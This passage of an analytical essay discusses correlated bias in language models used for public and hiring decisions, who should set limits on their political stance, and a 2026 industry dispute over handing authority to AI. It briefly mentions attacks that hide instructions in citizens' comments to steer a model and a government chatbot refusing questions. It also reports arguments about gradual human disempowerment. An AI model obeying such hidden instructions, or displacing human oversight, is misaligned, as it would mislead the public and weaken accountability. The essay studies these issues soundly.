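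Using a variety of language models may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simulation in which 20 employers each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews. If the employers' preferences had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of this agreement is harmless, because good models should agree about weak applicants. But *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that language models' biases are correlated, whereas racial bias among human employers varies widely from firm to firm. Models' political leanings could well be correlated too, since most tests place most models on the left.

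### Fixed places and fixed standards

Hedden and Raghavan object that the ten-office calculation assumes a fixed pass mark. Suppose instead that ten offices have one job each and 15 people apply. Someone whom the first office ranks second can still get the job at the second office. Five people will end up without a job whether or not the offices share a model, though sharing one changes which five. They add that a single model makes discrimination easier to detect, because the outcomes depend on one ranking.

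This is a good reply to the claim that shared models exclude more people from jobs or grants. It does not apply to benefits or asylum, where everyone who meets the standard should succeed. The danger there is that an appeal will repeat the first error. If a first official and an appeal official each wrongly reject 20% of valid claims, and their errors are independent, 4% of valid claims fail both times. This rises to 20% if both officials rely on the same model.

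The reply also does little to answer a political complaint, which is mainly about who loses. When officials lean in different directions, their leanings partly cancel out, but a shared model's lean takes places from the same side in every office. Hedden and Raghavan show that no group is at greater risk under a shared model if nothing is known about the model's biases. They accept that this can change when people know something about those biases, and tests of political leaning provide some of that knowledge.

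Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved for two employers that a shared model can make decisions worse overall even when it is more accurate than the people it replaces. The same effect appears when two funders can each pay for one of three proposals, worth 10, 5 and 1 to the public. A random draw decides which funder chooses first. A human panel ranks the proposals correctly 80% of the time, but otherwise puts the best one last. A model makes that mistake 8% of the time.

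Each funder does better on average with the model, whatever the other one does. But if both use it, the best proposal gets no money 8% of the time, whereas two separate panels would both miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. The average total value is 14.28 with the shared model and 14.64 with the panels. Sharing the model would be the better choice only if it missed the best proposal less than 4% of the time.

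The losses may be modest in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper bound on them in one model of a hiring market and concludes that they do not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that combining several models into one could work at least as well as using them separately, though they doubt whether this is practical.

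### The power to define neutrality

Opponents reply that a limit only transfers this power to whoever defines neutrality. That definition will affect every decision made with a compliant model, so a mistake in a national rule would affect the customers of every hiring tool rather than just one.

China's 2023 rules for generative AI services require outputs to reflect the "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. The state, rather than a company, therefore decides what political stance a model may take. But the rules have no more democratic legitimacy than a developer's private views. Chinese citizens cannot vote out the officials who wrote the rules, and the rules restrict criticism that might get them changed.

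A government's restrictions may also influence models beyond its borders. Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) covers a study published in July by the Oversight Board, a partly independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. As a user in Australia, the board made seven requests in English to ten commercial models, including requests for critical pamphlets, limericks and reasons to join a protest. The models were much more likely to criticise the authorities in places such as Chile, Japan and the United States than in countries that punish such criticism, including Cambodia, China and Turkey. Claude wrote pamphlets against President Trump and King Charles, but declined to write one against the Thai king, the Saudi crown prince or China's leader.

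The board could not determine the cause. It suggested that the models might have absorbed biases from their training data or companies might have weighed their legal risks. A separate study, published by American researchers in *Nature* in May, makes training data a plausible source. ChatGPT's answer in English was that China is not generally considered a democracy, while its answer in Chinese was that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had tried to influence chatbots, but they expect governments to try.

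Opponents of limits can use these results to show what happens when states decide what people may say. Supporters can answer that a government's stance may reach a model even if no rule applies to its developer, so setting no limits would leave that influence in place. An immigration office would have reason to worry if a model summarised a Saudi dissident's asylum claim too cautiously, although the Oversight Board tested requests for criticism, not summaries of evidence.

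### Free speech

In a democracy, a law that told developers which political views their models may express would also face a free-speech objection. *AI's Political Architecture* recounts a similar attempt in the United States, the Fairness Doctrine of 1949, which required radio and television stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Part of the justification was that only a limited number of stations could broadcast. Critics said that many stations avoided controversy instead. Regulators dropped the rule in 1987, arguing that Americans by then had plenty of other news sources.

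American courts would probably be hostile to a Fairness Doctrine for chatbots. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media, the Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech to promote its own idea of ideological balance. The scarcity argument is also weak, because people can choose among many chatbots, even if most of them lean the same way.

A limit on decisions is easier to defend, because a benefits claimant cannot choose which model reads the claim the way a television viewer can change the channel. The ACLU's distinction between what a model says and how an employer uses it applies here. A law could forbid a welfare office from considering a claimant's politics without regulating what chatbots say about welfare. A government can also decide what tools its own offices use, although a large buyer may use its contracts to pressure developers to change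 what they sell to everyone else.

### Who could set the limits

Legislatures have the best claim to settle contested questions of value, since voters elect them and they debate in public. But they are slow, and a majority can write its own politics into the rules. Colorado replaced its law on AI discrimination before the law's main duties took effect. Legislatures are better suited to deciding which grounds for a decision to prohibit, and who is accountable for the decision, than to specifying how to test a model.

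Agencies can write those tests and update them quickly. They answer to voters through the current government, so the meaning of neutrality can change after an election. Trump's order singles out DEI as a dogma, and a later president could single out something else. Agencies may also set limits that outsiders can't inspect, and it still isn't publicly known why the America.gov chatbot began refusing questions.

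Courts publish their reasons and can protect people whom the majority dislikes, as the judge did for the humanities scholars. But they are better at striking down bad rules than at designing good ones, and they can act only when someone sues, usually after the harm has happened.

At present, developers set most of the limits. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the companies write the policies and then train models to follow them. Developers know their models best and can correct a fault for every customer at once. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) warns that small groups of developers often define the norms, which can exclude people with other worldviews. Unhappy customers can switch to another developer, but the people whose applications a model scores are seldom its customers.

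Developers could instead disclose their models' leanings and let each deployer choose. This would spread the power among many deployers, and a council or ministry is at least accountable for its choice. But officials could pick the model whose leaning suits them, and they would have little choice if nearly all the models leaned left. Disclosure would help most if deployers also had to publish which model they chose and why.

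### Asking the public

Developers or agencies could also ask citizens what the limits should be. *AI's Political Architecture* argues that ordinary people's judgements of slant should guide the choice of a model's default worldview, rather than governments or a few technology executives making that choice. The survey behind the essay is somewhat encouraging because people in every political camp preferred unslanted answers. But nobody asked them how a model should score a grant proposal, or who should have the power to decide.

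Citizens took part more directly in a 2023 trial. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. About half of the resulting rules overlapped with Anthropic's own, and the public's version put more emphasis on balanced and objective information. A model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, but the two had similar political leanings.

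The organisers kept the rules that people of different outlooks supported. That is sensible for general principles, but it leaves the most divisive questions unanswered, which are the ones that matter most for political stance. The companies also decide how much weight to give the results. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, both OpenAI and Anthropic have experimented with public deliberation, but neither has fully built the results into its models.

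Citizens' views may not add up to a single answer in any case. *Justice After Identity* (2026) asks whether a model should follow average opinion, experts, democratic consensus, basic rights or the interests of the most vulnerable. It cites the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved in 1951 that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a few conditions that seem reasonable for a democracy. A panel of 30 citizens shows the kind of problem that arises:

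| Citizens | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Limit the model's stance | Disclose it | Ban models from the decision |
| 10 | Disclose it | Ban models from the decision | Limit the model's stance |
| 10 | Ban models from the decision | Limit the model's stance | Disclose it |

Limiting beats disclosing by 20 votes to 10, disclosing beats banning by 20 to 10, and banning beats limiting by 20 to 10. Whichever option wins, 20 people would have preferred one of the others. If the panel votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third option always wins. A company or ministry that runs such a panel could therefore get the answer it wants by setting the order of the votes, without misleading anyone.

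A citizen panel can consider only a few questions, but language models might help extend citizen input to more. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used data from volunteers in Brazil who chose between pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. Models trained on some of these choices predicted the rest more accurately than assuming that people on the left or right always back their own candidate's proposals. An agency could use such predictions to estimate public opinion on many detailed criteria, but it would be relying on a model to help set limits on models. Gudiño-Rosero also studies attacks in which participants hide instructions in their comments to steer the group's conclusion.

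### The dispute of November 2026

Everyone who wants to set limits assumes that models should have some role in these decisions. In November 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about how large that role should be. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees expect people to hand authority to superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than any human) and think that in many cases they should. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying earlier that society will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. The reasoning is that, for example, it makes sense for people to drive much less once self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers.

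Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He accused rivals of using slogans about human control while building the same kinds of products.

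Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reported that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei. Axios stood by its story. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Amodei's record contains evidence for both readings, since Mills also quotes him saying that in many cases people will want to stay in charge, even if they decide worse.

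Amodei distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Consequential decisions don't fall clearly into either category. A model that scores every application for housing money completes a task, but it also exercises public power over the applicants. Driving is also a weak comparison because anyone can count crashes and nearly everyone wants fewer, while no such count can show which housing a town should pay for.

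Some people conclude that such decisions must stay with humans. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, makes a broad case for human control of institutions in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay that gives his own views, not the company's. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports Ball's explanation that people in the industry share this consensus because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

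*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that replacing people with AI can weaken voting and other forms of control without any sudden takeover. For example, a government that needs hundreds of caseworkers to carry out a policy depends on their cooperation, and some of them may object to an unlawful order or report it. If the government needs only a model and two officials, it has fewer people to persuade.

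Critics of the companies doubt that these statements mean much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, writes that most AI leaders know a handover is unpopular but have no better plan, and that every alternative he finds is worse, except not building superintelligent AI. Keeping people in charge of today's grants and benefits is far easier, because people made all of these decisions until recently.

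An official can still sign a decision without really making it, as the budget experiment and the cancelled humanities grants showed. To make the decision, the official needs time to read the file, the authority to overrule the model, and a duty to explain the decision to the applicant without citing the model's score as the reason.
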